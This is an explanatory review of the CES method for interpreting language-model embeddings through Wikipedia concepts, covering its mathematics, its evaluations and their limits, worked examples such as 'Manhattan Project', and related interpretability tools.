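# Simhi and Markovitch's "Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization"

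## How the method turns a vector into named concepts

Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES) translates the vectors inside a language model, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, into scores for named Wikipedia categories. Adi Simhi and Shaul Markovitch describe it in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, which first went online on August 22, 2022, and appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Simhi did the work for a master's degree at the Technion, with Markovitch as her advisor, and presented it there in a thesis seminar in September 2022.

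An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. Most of the paper's experiments use a sentence-embedding model that Simhi and Markovitch call SRoBERTa (its public name is all-distilroberta-v1), which turns any sentence into 768 numbers. Each sentence can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 axes, called the latent space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions.

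Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is calculated by scaling each vector to length 1, multiplying the two vectors number by number, and adding up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Why single dimensions are hard to read

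The individual numbers in an embedding usually don't stand for anything in particular. For example, rotating a two-dimensional latent space by 90 degrees changes the embedding l = (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), but leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. If a model's behaviour depends only on those angles, both versions work equally well, so training doesn't favour either one.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared the vectors for about 20,000 English words in two older word-embedding systems, FastText and Word2Vec. A word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 when compared coordinate by coordinate, about what unrelated vectors would give. The researchers then re-described each word by its cosine similarities to 300 randomly drawn anchor words, using the same anchors in both systems. The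 average similarity rose to 0.86. So the two systems had learned much the same arrangement of words, but along different axes.

Before CES, researchers had tried several ways around the problem. One was to keep the dimensions and look for a meaning in each. *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation* (Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, 2019) describes a method of this kind by Senel and colleagues, which links the dimensions of a word-vector space to concepts through a linear mapping. Another was to rotate the space until its axes line up with something a person can name. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, but it adds no axes, and the concepts a reader cares about may not lie at right angles to one another. A third was to train a different model. Koç and colleagues changed the training objective of GloVe, a word-embedding system, so that its dimensions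 would match chosen concepts. As Schwarzenberg and colleagues point out, this doesn't interpret vectors in the original space. That is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find out what is wrong with a model already in use.

CES gives each vector a second description in a concept space whose dimensions are named from the start. It leaves the model and its latent space unchanged.

### The conversion

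The method needs three ingredients. The first is the model, written f, which maps a text to a vector. The second is a set C of n concepts. The third is a function tau that turns a concept into a piece of text, because f accepts only text; the simplest choice is the concept's own name. Feeding tau's output for each concept into f gives n concept vectors, c1 to cn, which lie in the same latent space as the embeddings under study. For any latent vector l, the concept vector is then

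CES(l) = (sim(l, c1), sim(l, c2), ..., sim(l, cn))

where sim is cosine similarity. There is nothing to train. To read the result, one sorts the scores and looks at the names at the top.

Suppose l is again (0.6, 0.8) and there are three concepts, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1, so each similarity is the dot product of l and the concept vector. The first concept scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, the second scores 0.8, and the third ranks first with 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Rotating the latent space by 90 degrees would turn the concept vectors along with l, so the three scores would not change.

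With normalised vectors, the conversion is one matrix multiplication, CES(l) = Ml, where the rows of M are the concept vectors. In the toy case, M has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and multiplying it by l gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.96). The model has to process each concept only once. After that, converting another embedding takes almost no computation.

The matrix form also makes it easier to see that the scores can overlap, so they are not separate components that add up to the text. In the toy case, the third score is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so it adds no information, even though it is the one a reader would notice. With fewer concepts than latent dimensions, some information is lost. For example, 706 scores cannot determine all 768 numbers in an embedding, so two different embeddings can have the same concept vector. With several thousand concepts, one could in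 principle recover the embedding exactly, provided the concepts' own embeddings together span all 768 dimensions. But this would require the full list of scores, and a person reading only the top five names sees much less.

Moschella and colleagues use the same formula with ordinary data points as anchors instead of concepts. They wanted parts of separately trained models to work together, so their anchors did not need readable names. But their analysis explains why CES can be used to compare models. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the latent space does not change cosine similarities, so two models with incompatible coordinates can still be scored on the same list of concepts. Shifting the whole space does change the similarities. If a model's embeddings are all off-centre in the same direction, every text will look somewhat similar to every concept.

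Three years before the first version of CES, Schwarzenberg and colleagues had reasons to doubt that cosine similarity is a good enough measure of what a vector "contains". They used it as the baseline for their own method, in which a small neural network learns to map Word2Vec vectors to 637 concepts from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a large database of pairs such as "chair" and "furniture". For the word "listening", cosine similarity gave high scores to concepts such as "personality", "filling" and "great". The trained network suppressed these and concentrated its scores on fewer concepts. The researchers compared the top 25 concepts from each method and judged the network's list more fitting.

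The two methods serve different purposes, so I would not count this as a defeat for cosine similarity. The network had learned from 524 negative examples for every positive one, which would favor scores near zero for most concepts. It also did not reproduce the database's labels very well. Its overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.22, with 0.81 for "province" and 0 for "location". More importantly, if a model does place "listening" close to "filling", a description of the model should include that. A network trained on an outside database of sensible pairs will tend to remove such oddities. CES has no trained component that could remove them, which is an advantage for debugging, though it produces a longer and noisier list.

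Tau is a weaker part of the method because a concept's vector depends on the words that stand in for it, and a bare category name is short and sometimes ambiguous. When a strange concept ranks near the top, the model may have misplaced either the text or the category's name, and the score alone doesn't show which. The paper also describes a variant of the basic tau. In a February 2023 post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, Simhi wrote that other ways of mapping the latent space to the concept space still needed testing.

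### A concept space from Wikipedia

The formula works with any set of concepts. Simhi and Markovitch take theirs from Wikipedia's category graph, in which volunteers file each category under one or more broader ones. A category's depth in the graph roughly indicates how general it is. The three levels they use contain 37, 706 and 3,467 concepts. The first level can describe a text about a tennis final only in very broad terms. The third allows much finer distinctions, but it also includes thousands of categories that have nothing to do with tennis.

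The choice of concepts limits what the method can show. If a model distinguishes two kinds of text along a direction that isn't close to any category, their concept vectors will barely differ. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), which builds on the work of Moschella and colleagues, notes that anchors limit the quality of this kind of representation when they are redundant or leave parts of the space uncovered. Its remedy is to learn anchors that are mixtures of data points. CES cannot easily do the same because it needs concepts with names, which a mixture of forty data points lacks.

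The category graph also needs cleaning. A Wikipedia category often has many parents, and some of these links reflect only a loose association, not a real "is a kind of" relation. When the method later replaces or supplements a broad concept with its children, a loose link may bring in a child that doesn't belong there. Simhi and Markovitch therefore give each link between a category and a parent a "siblings score" (siblings are categories that share a parent) and remove the lowest-scoring 35% of each category's parent links. A category with 20 parents, for example, loses seven of those links.

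This rule is crude because it removes the same share of parents from every category. A category with 20 parents loses seven and keeps 13, whether the parents are all sensible or all poor.

### Selective refinement

A fixed level is an awkward compromise. For a collection of medical abstracts, it would be useful to have dozens of medical concepts and perhaps only one for sport. Simhi and Markovitch's algorithm therefore starts with a coarse concept space and makes it finer only where that helps with the texts being studied. It takes a sample of these texts, called the contextual text, and works roughly as follows.

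1. Begin with a small set of broad concepts, such as the 37 at the first level.
2. Use the contextual text to select one concept in the current set for splitting.
3. Look up that concept's children in the cleaned category graph and add them to the set.
4. If a setting called removeP is on, delete the parent concept. By default it is off, and the parent stays.
5. Go back to step 2 with the enlarged set, until the concept space is as fine as required.

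If every article in a sports section scores high on "Sports", that dimension does little to distinguish the articles. Splitting the concept adds its children as dimensions, which may distinguish them better. The finished space is detailed on some topics and coarse on others, and two people who start from different contextual texts will get different lists of concepts for the same model.

The algorithm also uses class labels, the tags such as "sport" or "business" that come with the texts in a classification data set. This is sensible if the aim is a concept space suited to a particular task. The human labels then have some influence on which concepts are available, though the scores on those concepts still come from the model. If the same data set is also used to test how well the concept space matches the model, the concepts have an advantage because its labels helped select them.

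The algorithm as printed can get stuck when the parent is left in the set, because nothing prevents step 2 from selecting it again. Suppose the loop selects "Sports", adds its children, and then selects "Sports" again in the next round. Its children are already there, so the set does not change. The following round starts from the same set and the same texts, so it selects "Sports" again, and this repeats forever. A simple fix is to keep a list of the concepts already split and skip them. A working program would need something like this, but the pseudocode omits it. Turning removeP on avoids the immediate repetition because it removes the parent. An appendix to the paper compares the two settings.

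### Explicit semantic analysis

In *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2007), Markovitch and Evgeniy Gabrilovich, both at the Technion, represented a text as a weighted list of Wikipedia concepts and compared texts by the cosine similarity of their lists. CES very likely developed from this method, since the two share an author, a source of concepts and a measure of similarity.

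Gabrilovich and Markovitch describe the full procedure in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, a 2009 journal paper that they put online in 2014. Their concepts are Wikipedia articles, excluding category pages. They started with a November 2005 snapshot of 910,989 articles and dropped those that were very short, had few links, or dealt with specific dates, which left 171,332. They then built a table with a row for each word and a column for each article. An entry is large if the word occurs often in that article and in few others. Its value is (1 + log c) × log(n/df), where c is the number of times the word occurs in the article, n is the number of articles, and df is the number of articles that contain the word. If the word doesn't occur in the article, the entry is 0. After normalisation, a word's meaning is its row, and a text's meaning is the average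 of its words' rows.

Averaging the rows helps to resolve ambiguous words. The row for "mouse" has high values for both the rodent and the computer device, and the row for "screen" has high values for both window screens and computer screens. In a sentence about buying a mouse and a screen, the computing concepts get the highest averages because they have high values in both rows.

The method's scores agreed well with people's judgments of how related two words or texts are, which was the main test at the time. On 353 pairs of nouns, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the average human rating, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier method. On pairs of short news documents, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.60.

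Explicit semantic analysis takes its weights from the text of Wikipedia. When Gabrilovich and Markovitch applied it to "Bernanke takes charge", it returned the Federal Reserve and monetarism because of what Wikipedia's editors had written. The method has no separate model to misrepresent, so an odd concept is a mistake about the text. In CES, Wikipedia contributes only the names of the concepts and the links between them. The weights come from the model under study, so replacing SRoBERTa with another model changes the scores even though the encyclopedia stays the same. An odd concept in CES may therefore accurately reflect a mistake in the model, so human judgments of relatedness, the natural test for the older method, cannot settle whether CES works.

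Gabrilovich and Markovitch's older work also suggests caution about hierarchies. When they tried the Open Directory Project, a web directory with nested categories, as a second source of concepts, the correlation on noun pairs fell to 0.65. They offered two explanations: the directory's texts, which they had gathered from the web, were noisy, and its nested categories violated the principle that the axes of such a space should be as independent as possible. Their experiment does not separate the two. CES takes no text from its hierarchy, so it would not inherit the noise, but it does have the overlap. By default, selective refinement keeps "Sports" in the list with its children, so a text about tennis can score high on all of them at once.

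## Tests of whether the concepts match the model

An accurate description of a model should lead to the same decisions as the model's own vectors, including the same mistakes. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* reports two main kinds of test based on this idea. In one, classifiers use the full list of concept scores. In the other, people or other models choose a class from only a few concept names.

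### Agreement between classifiers

Simhi and Markovitch used seven datasets of texts sorted by topic, including AG News (news stories in four classes), R8 (Reuters newswire), Ohsumed (medical abstracts) and 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussion groups). For each dataset, they trained one classifier on SRoBERTa's vectors and another of the same type on CES vectors. The concept space had 768 concepts, to match the 768 numbers in an SRoBERTa embedding.

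Simhi and Markovitch used two types of classifier. A random forest takes the most common answer from many decision trees, each of which splits the texts by one number at a time, such as whether the score for a concept is above 0.3. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training texts whose vectors are closest to the new text's vector and gives the new text their label.

Accuracy alone would not show whether the two versions behave alike. In *Concept Layers*, a successor to CES, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) point out that two models can both be 90% accurate and still disagree on 20% of their predictions, if they make their mistakes on different texts. Suppose SRoBERTa places a story about a football club's debts among the sports stories, although the story is labelled "business". Faithful concept scores should lead to the same mistake. If they led to the right answer instead, accuracy would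 go up, but CES would have misdescribed the model.

On AG News, the two versions gave the same label to 87% of the texts. Some of this would happen by luck. With four equally common classes, two classifiers that guessed at random would match a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.87 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.83

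The chance term is harder to work out when some classes are more common than others, as in R8 and Ohsumed. For example, if two classifiers each put 80% of texts in one class and 20% in another, they would agree by chance 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the two classes were equally common. A raw agreement of 0.87 would then give a kappa of only 0.59.

Across the seven datasets, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 for random forests and from 0.73 to 0.97 for nearest neighbours. The forests may have done worse at the low end because each split in a tree uses a single number from the vector. Changing the axes changes which splits are available, even if the vectors still hold the same information. Two forests grown from different random seeds would also disagree on some texts, so a kappa below 1 is partly due to randomness in training the forests.

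The match was clearly imperfect on 20 Newsgroups, where switching to concept scores lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. The two classifiers must therefore have disagreed on at least 11.6% of the posts. Some groups cover very similar topics, such as hardware for two brands of computer, which a list of 768 general concepts may separate poorly.

Another test used the latent vectors, and then the concept vectors, to determine which of two texts was more similar to a third. The two answers agreed 82% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64. This test is more direct than classification because it compares the vectors without a trained classifier.

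### The random-words objection

Simhi and Markovitch raise a serious objection to their own classifier test. If someone kept SRoBERTa's 768 dimensions unchanged and assigned a random word to each, a classifier would receive the same numbers, so agreement would be perfect even though the words would explain nothing.

The objection also applies to CES, though this follows from the algebra and was not measured in the experiments. If the vectors of the 768 concepts are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the conversion matrix has an inverse, so the scores keep everything a classifier could learn from the embedding. This would still be true if the concepts were badly chosen, or if someone shuffled their names after computing the scores. For example, swapping the names "Sports" and "Medicine" would not change the classifier's predictions.

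Agreement still falls short of 1 because a conversion can keep all the information and yet change which texts look similar. Take a latent space with two dimensions and two concepts, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A text at (1, 0) gets the scores (1, 0.8), and a text at (0, 1) gets (0, 0.6). The texts' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0, but their score vectors have a similarity of 0.62 because the two concepts overlap. One could still recover both embeddings from the scores, but the texts would now count as fairly close in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

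This effect could be strong with hundreds of overlapping concepts. Bidusa and Markovitch warn that the concepts' vectors may be correlated, which can make the matrix poorly conditioned. Some differences between embeddings then shrink to tiny differences in the scores, which are still there in principle but may be hard for a classifier to use. So a low kappa may reflect overlap between the concepts, and neither a low nor a high kappa shows whether the names are right.

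Moschella and colleagues' experiments with unnamed anchors show that the names matter little for this kind of test. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, classifiers that used similarities to the anchors had an F1 score of 97.4 out of 100, compared with 98.6 for classifiers that used the original vectors. On TREC, a dataset of questions, the scores were 88.1 and 91.7. On English product reviews, the score was 91.5 with the original vectors, 90.1 with other reviews as anchors, and 90.5 with unrelated Wikipedia sentences as anchors. These scores don't show whether the classifiers made the same mistakes, but they do show that similarities to almost arbitrary texts can preserve most of what a classifier needs.

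Bidusa and Markovitch's *Concept Layers* is a more striking example. They built Wikipedia concepts into a small sentence-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. At one or two points in the model, they converted its 384-number vector into scores for 100 concepts and back into 384 numbers. This necessarily loses information, so the argument about an invertible matrix doesn't apply. They then retrained the later layers to make up for the loss. Classifiers trained on the altered models agreed with the original on 93% to 99% of texts across three datasets.

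The concepts for one of these datasets, Yelp reviews, included "Pubs" and "Cuisine", but also "Potato museums", "Veto" and "Entertainment in Chennai". Agreement on Yelp was still about 94%, partly because the retraining aimed to make the altered model's vectors match the original's. The high agreement is therefore no evidence that a concept like "Veto" is useful for understanding a restaurant review.

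The classifier tests still rule out concepts that all point in nearly the same direction or that miss the distinctions the model makes between topics, because agreement would then drop sharply. The appendices to the CES paper include sensitivity tests, which vary settings such as whether the method keeps a broad concept after adding its children to the list. Such tests can show that good agreement doesn't depend on one particular configuration, but they can't resolve the objection about random words, which applies to every configuration.

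### What people could tell from three concepts

To test whether people could use the concept names, Simhi and Markovitch asked three graduate students to classify texts they couldn't see. For each text, the students saw only the three highest-scoring concepts and chose between two classes. The researchers compared the students' majority vote with the answer of a classifier trained on SRoBERTa's vectors. They used four datasets, with 17 texts from Ohsumed and 20 from each of the others.

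Simhi and Markovitch chose the cases so that the random forest was right on only about half of them, which is the best feature of the test. A student who always found a text's true topic would agree with the forest only about half the time, no better than chance. Students can do better only if the concepts lead them to the same mistakes as the forest. On an ordinary sample, the forest would usually be right, so students who worked out the true topic would usually agree with it, and high agreement would show only that the concepts fit the text.

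Agreement with the forest was 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.65. A score of 0.85 means the students matched the forest on 17 of 20 cases. If the forest was wrong on exactly ten of the 20, at most ten of those matches were correct answers, so the students repeated at least seven of its mistakes. Coin flips would produce 17 or more matches with a probability of about 0.001, and 16 or more, a score of at least 0.80, with a probability of about 0.006.

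The two lower scores are much weaker evidence. Coin flips would equal or beat 13 out of 20 about 13% of the time, and the Ohsumed score of 11 out of 17 about 17% of the time. In total, the students matched the forest in 57 of 77 cases (74%), which is very unlikely to be luck. But the test is too small to tell whether the concepts work less well on some datasets or whether the two lower scores were just unlucky.

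Simhi and Markovitch also compared the students' answers with a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new text to the class with the closest average. Agreement was 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75. These figures look more consistent than the forest's, but they are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the cases based on the forest's mistakes. The nearest-centroid classifier may have been right on more than half of them. If it was right on three quarters, a student who always chose the true class would agree with it 75% of the time. The comparison with the forest is therefore better evidence that the concepts reflect the model's mistakes.

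The test used only the top 20% of the concepts, and the paper doesn't explain this selection, which makes the results harder to judge. If it favoured concepts that separate the two classes well, the students had an easier task than someone debugging a model with an unfiltered list. The majority vote probably helped too, since it can cancel out one student's mistake, and a person debugging alone wouldn't have it.

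The task was also fairly coarse. Choosing between sport and business only requires the three concepts to be roughly about sport. "Sports venues", "Ice hockey" and "Athletes" would all lead to the same answer, so the test can't show whether CES picked the best of the three. It supports using the top concepts to see which broad topic the model has assigned to a text. It is much weaker evidence about the finer concepts, even though being able to add them where they are useful is one of the method's claimed advantages.

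### Other models as readers

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Simhi and Markovitch repeated the test with three embedding models in place of the students. This also let them compare CES with rival methods that keep the latent space's own dimensions and name each one. Those methods describe a text using the names of the dimensions on which it has high values. CES did better in 22 of 24 comparisons.

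This partly answers the random-words objection. A method that names the existing dimensions doesn't change the numbers, so it would get a perfect score on the classifier test. In this test the rater sees the names, so a method with poor names should do badly. The result fits the argument that single dimensions of a latent space usually have no meaning of their own, so even the best name for one will fit poorly.

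However, 22 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons reused the same small sets of texts and so were not independent. If CES happened to describe a few texts in one set especially well, this could help it in several comparisons. CES is probably better than these rival methods on these texts, but testing on a larger set of new texts would be more convincing than adding raters for the old ones.

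Model raters may also have picked up some of the same odd associations as SRoBERTa, since they too learned from large amounts of text. If SRoBERTa places a medical abstract close to a strange category, another embedding model might do the same, while a person would be baffled by the link. The method is meant for people, so the students' 77 cases matter more than the size of the models' lead.

### Random features that look meaningful

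Research on property inference, a related family of methods, shows how easily meaningless labels can score well on a test. Researchers train a mapping from a word's embedding to the properties that people associate with the word, such as "bird" and "scavenger" for "raven". If the mapping predicts the properties well, researchers often conclude that the embedding contains them.

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this conclusion with embeddings from the input layer of BERT, an older language model. Using a list of 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, they compared the ten properties for which the mapping predicted the highest values with the properties people had given. The F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25. They then tested whether the mapping could reproduce the correct properties when given them as input, and it scored only 0.27.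 Most of the shortfall therefore came from the mapping and the sparse data, so the score was weak evidence of what BERT's embeddings contain.

They also replaced each noun's categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, and kept its other properties. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is less damning than it sounds, because a noun has about 13 properties on average and only some of them are categories (three for "raven"), so much of what the mapping had to predict was still correct.

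Another of their controls, which is harder to dismiss, used a dataset in which people had rated how strongly words relate to 62 qualities, such as brightness. They replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality. A mapping from BERT's embeddings predicted the order of these nonsense values with a correlation of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.74 for the real ratings. The researchers suspect that the many tied values inflated the score. When they instead checked whether the predicted values gave each word the right nearest neighbours, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the nonsense values 0.30. They concluded that such mappings capture which words are similar, but not the properties that make them similar.

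Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, combine these results with a critique of attention maps, which show how strongly a model links the words in a sentence. They write that randomly reassigned properties reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones, which is harsher than their numbers support. In their table, the reassigned properties scored 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30 on the three datasets, while the real ones scored 0.25, 0.18 and 0.74. The reassigned properties did score far higher than a matrix of random numbers, which scored only 0.01 on all three.

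Most of this criticism doesn't apply to CES. The artefacts arise when researchers train a mapping on a limited set of examples and treat its accuracy as evidence, and CES has no trained mapping. The critique of attention maps doesn't apply to CES on whole sentences either, because it concerns the assumption that a vector deep inside the model still represents the word at its position. Interpreting a sentence embedding doesn't require that assumption.

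The distinction between similarity and properties still applies to CES. A high score for "Sports" means the model places the text near the word "Sports". The text might be there because it is about sport, or because it shares a style or a set of common words with the category's name. Herasimchyk and colleagues are right that the same similarity can have different causes, and CES can't tell them apart.

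Their controls also suggest repeating the rater test with the concept names shuffled and the scores unchanged, so that the raters see a new top three. Agreement with the forest should drop to about half. If it stayed well above that, something other than the names would be helping the raters, such as how the researchers selected the concepts. This check could never reveal a problem with the classifier test, because shuffling the names would not change its result.

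Another approach is to change a concept's score inside the model and see how the output changes. Bidusa and Markovitch tried this on Yelp reviews by turning down "Economy" in a model with a built-in concept layer. The model's label for some reviews that complained about high prices changed from negative to positive, as one would hope if the name is right. But they show only a few examples and don't report how many reviews with no complaint about prices also changed. Turning down an unrelated concept, such as "Potato museums", by the same amount would have made a good comparison.

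## What the method shows about single texts, models and layers

*Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* also includes worked examples, in which Simhi and Markovitch read the top concepts for one text and draw a conclusion about the model. They chose the examples themselves, so the examples show what kinds of things the method can find, but not how often it finds them.

### Three news sentences

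The main demonstration lists SRoBERTa's top concepts for each of three sentences from CNN, at different depths of the concept space. The concept names become more specific with depth, as one would expect.

Deeper spaces also contain more concepts whose names may resemble the sentence for a bad reason, such as a shared word. The top three concepts are 8% of a space of 37 but only 0.1% of a space of 3,467, so a few bad matches can push sensible names off a short list.

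For a sentence about a contagious virus, the top concepts included "Viral marketing". "Viral" could mean several things by itself, but "viral marketing" is always about advertising. A model that puts the phrase close to a story about disease is giving too much weight to the word "viral". So the match probably reveals a weakness in SRoBERTa, though the weakness may be in how it represents the category's name rather than the news sentence.

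For example, suppose one axis of the latent space stands for disease and another for marketing, and the model represents "Viral marketing" as an equal mixture of both, (0.71, 0.71). A sentence purely about disease, at (1, 0), would have a similarity of 0.71 to "Viral marketing". That could be enough to rank the category above many medical ones, even though the sentence has nothing to do with marketing.

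The rest of the list helps tell the two explanations apart. If SRoBERTa had confused the sentence with something about marketing, other marketing categories, such as "Advertising", should also rank high. In the toy example, a concept at (0, 1) would score 0. One could also replace the category's name with a sentence explaining viral marketing. If the match disappeared, the short name was the problem. A person who sees only the top few names can't make either check, and might waste time looking for marketing language in the model's training data.

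### Barcelona and the Manhattan Project

Simhi and Markovitch also used CES to compare models. They gave three sentence-embedding models the text "FC Barcelona". The top concepts for SBERT, an older model, were about Spanish politics and Catalan culture, while those for the other two were mostly about sport. For "Manhattan Project", the contrast was between New York nightlife and nuclear technology.

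These examples are the most convincing in the paper because they use the method to do something that is hard with the models' raw vectors. Comparing the order of the concepts is safer than comparing their scores, since a score of 0.7 may be ordinary in one model and exceptional in another.

SBERT's placement of Barcelona near Catalan culture reflects a real connection, because the club has long been a symbol of Catalan identity. The result therefore doesn't show that SBERT is worse, though an app for sports news would do better with one of the other models. The nightlife reading of "Manhattan Project" is much closer to a plain mistake. The project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and its only link to New York's bars is the word "Manhattan". As with "Viral marketing", one word seems to have determined the placement of a two-word phrase.

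Both texts are also very short, which probably exaggerates the differences between models. In a full sentence about physicists and uranium, the other words would move the embedding towards nuclear technology. The examples are good evidence about how these models treat bare names, which people often type into search engines, but weaker evidence about how they treat articles.

To check the readings, Simhi and Markovitch measured how similar each model's embedding of the text was to its embeddings of two further phrases. This check could have failed. For example, if a category's name has a similarity of 0.6 to the text and 0.9 to a new phrase, the phrase's similarity to the text could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. If the new phrase is also close to the text, the reading doesn't depend on the category's exact wording.

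But the check is only partly independent, since it uses the same model and the same cosine similarity as CES. It is a bit like adding two more concepts to the list and looking at their scores. If cosine similarity misrepresents a model, the check will mislead in the same way.

Many search engines rank texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a high similarity between "Manhattan Project" and nightlife is a fault their users would notice. Showing that the model lacks information about the bomb programme would require other evidence, because a classifier trained on the same embeddings might still separate the project from New York's bars, using differences that have little effect on cosine similarity.

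### The examples that did not survive

The first version of the paper, from August 2022, also discussed "Amy Winehouse" and "Donald Trump", which the published version leaves out. One comparison in the earlier version was between similarities of 0.778 and 0.780.

These numbers correspond to angles of about 38.9 and 38.7 degrees, less than a fifth of a degree apart. Adding a first name or a full stop to one of the phrases could easily reverse the order. The numbers therefore give almost no support for the reading, though it may still be right. A better check would use ten or twenty phrases for each side and count how often the order holds.

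Lists of top concepts have the same problem, and it is harder to notice because they show only the order. If 706 concepts had scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, a change of 0.002 would move a concept by about 14 places. Someone who sees a concept drop from 3rd to 17th might think the model's interpretation of the text had changed, when the score had barely moved. Printing the scores next to the names would help.

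### Following a word through the layers

Language models process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has one vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Simhi and Markovitch used CES to follow the text "Government" through the layers of two older models, BERT and GPT-2. They averaged the token vectors at each layer into one, converted it into concept scores, and plotted how the ranks of six concepts changed from layer to layer. Simhi's LessWrong post of February 28, 2023 includes a similar picture for the text "Manhattan Project" in BERT.

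In this use of CES, each layer works like a separate embedding model. The concept names go through the same layers as the text, so their vectors lie in the same space as the vector being studied.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, also interprets a model layer by layer. A language model normally predicts the next token by multiplying its last hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes the result as what the model would predict if it had to make its prediction at that layer. The logit lens produces a list of likely next tokens, while CES produces a list of topics.

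The logit lens uses a matrix that is part of the model, so at the last layer its reading is exactly the model's prediction. CES compares the hidden state with the names of Wikipedia categories, which the model itself does not do at any layer. But CES can describe a whole phrase with a concept such as "Nuclear technology", which no single token expresses well.

The logit lens also needs access to the model's internals. For ordinary sentence embeddings, CES needs only the vectors that the model returns, so it would work on a commercial model behind an online service. CES does need the hidden states when it follows a text through the layers.

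Early layers are a problem for both methods. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how language models choose between writing systems, warns that training doesn't prepare intermediate hidden states for the final matrix, so the logit lens can be unreliable on them, especially in early layers. It therefore analyzes only the last ten layers, and treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded from the hidden states, without assuming that they cause the output.

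CES avoids the mismatch between layers, but its assumption about averages is just as questionable. Simhi and Markovitch's main model, SRoBERTa, learned to produce sentence vectors whose angles reflect similarity in meaning. But BERT learned to fill in missing words and GPT-2 to predict the next one, and neither task requires the average of the model's token vectors to have a meaningful direction.

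Results in *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) suggest that this makes a large difference. Plain BERT's cosine similarities had an average correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of sentence similarity across seven tests. Counting words gave 0.56, GloVe's word vectors gave 0.63, and SBERT, which is BERT with extra training on pairs of sentences, gave 0.77. The figures don't cover BERT's individual layers, but they are a good reason to distrust concept scores that depend on the angles between its vectors.

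BERT adds special markers at the beginning and end of every text. If the average includes them, a one-token text such as "Government" contributes only a third of the average, so the ranks of the six concepts may partly reflect how BERT handles the markers. Tracing some unrelated words through the same layers would show how much of the pattern is specific to "Government".

Even an accurate trace would not show what the model does with the information. *PatchLens* points out that, in the logit lens, later layers may overwrite the top token, and information the model relies on may never appear near the top. The same limit applies to a concept that rises to first place at one layer and then falls.

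### The missing debugging experiment

Simhi and Markovitch present debugging as a reason to understand embeddings in the abstract and as a use for CES in the conclusion, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that they ran no debugging experiment. I think the limitations section describes the evidence better. The nightlife example shows that CES can point to a possible bug, which is useful, but debugging also involves confirming the problem and fixing it.

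Such an experiment could have been simple. One could have predicted from the concept list that a search for "Manhattan Project" would return articles about bars, run the search on a news archive, and then retrained the model on a few hundred names that contain misleading words. If this improved searches for other such names more than retraining on names chosen without CES did, the result would have justified the claim.

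### Readable embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now learn the concepts from the model's own vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions, or "features". The rationale, according to *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), is that networks can store more features than they have dimensions because only a few are active at a time. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, used 12,288 features for a model with 1,024-number embeddings and allowed at most 32 to be active for any sentence. The active features accounted for about 93% of the variation in the embeddings. GPT-4o-mini then named features based on the sentences that activated them most, or marked them unlabelable if it found no common pattern. A list of Wikipedia categories would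 almost certainly miss some of these features, such as "Reference to Number 21".

Learned features also make it easier to intervene. Shin and Kim took a search query about safety guidelines for machinery operators, set the "Industrial Safety" feature to zero, and rebuilt the embedding. The former top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations moved up. This is only a demonstration on selected queries, but it tells us more than a list of feature names would. However, the names are guesses made after training, and a feature may not have one clear meaning. One of Shin and Kim's features responded to the Dutch football club Ajax, a warship called Ajax and the Greek hero. Learning the concepts therefore doesn't prevent the kind of confusion seen with "Viral marketing". A fixed list is also better for comparing models, because two separately trained autoencoders will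 generally have different features.

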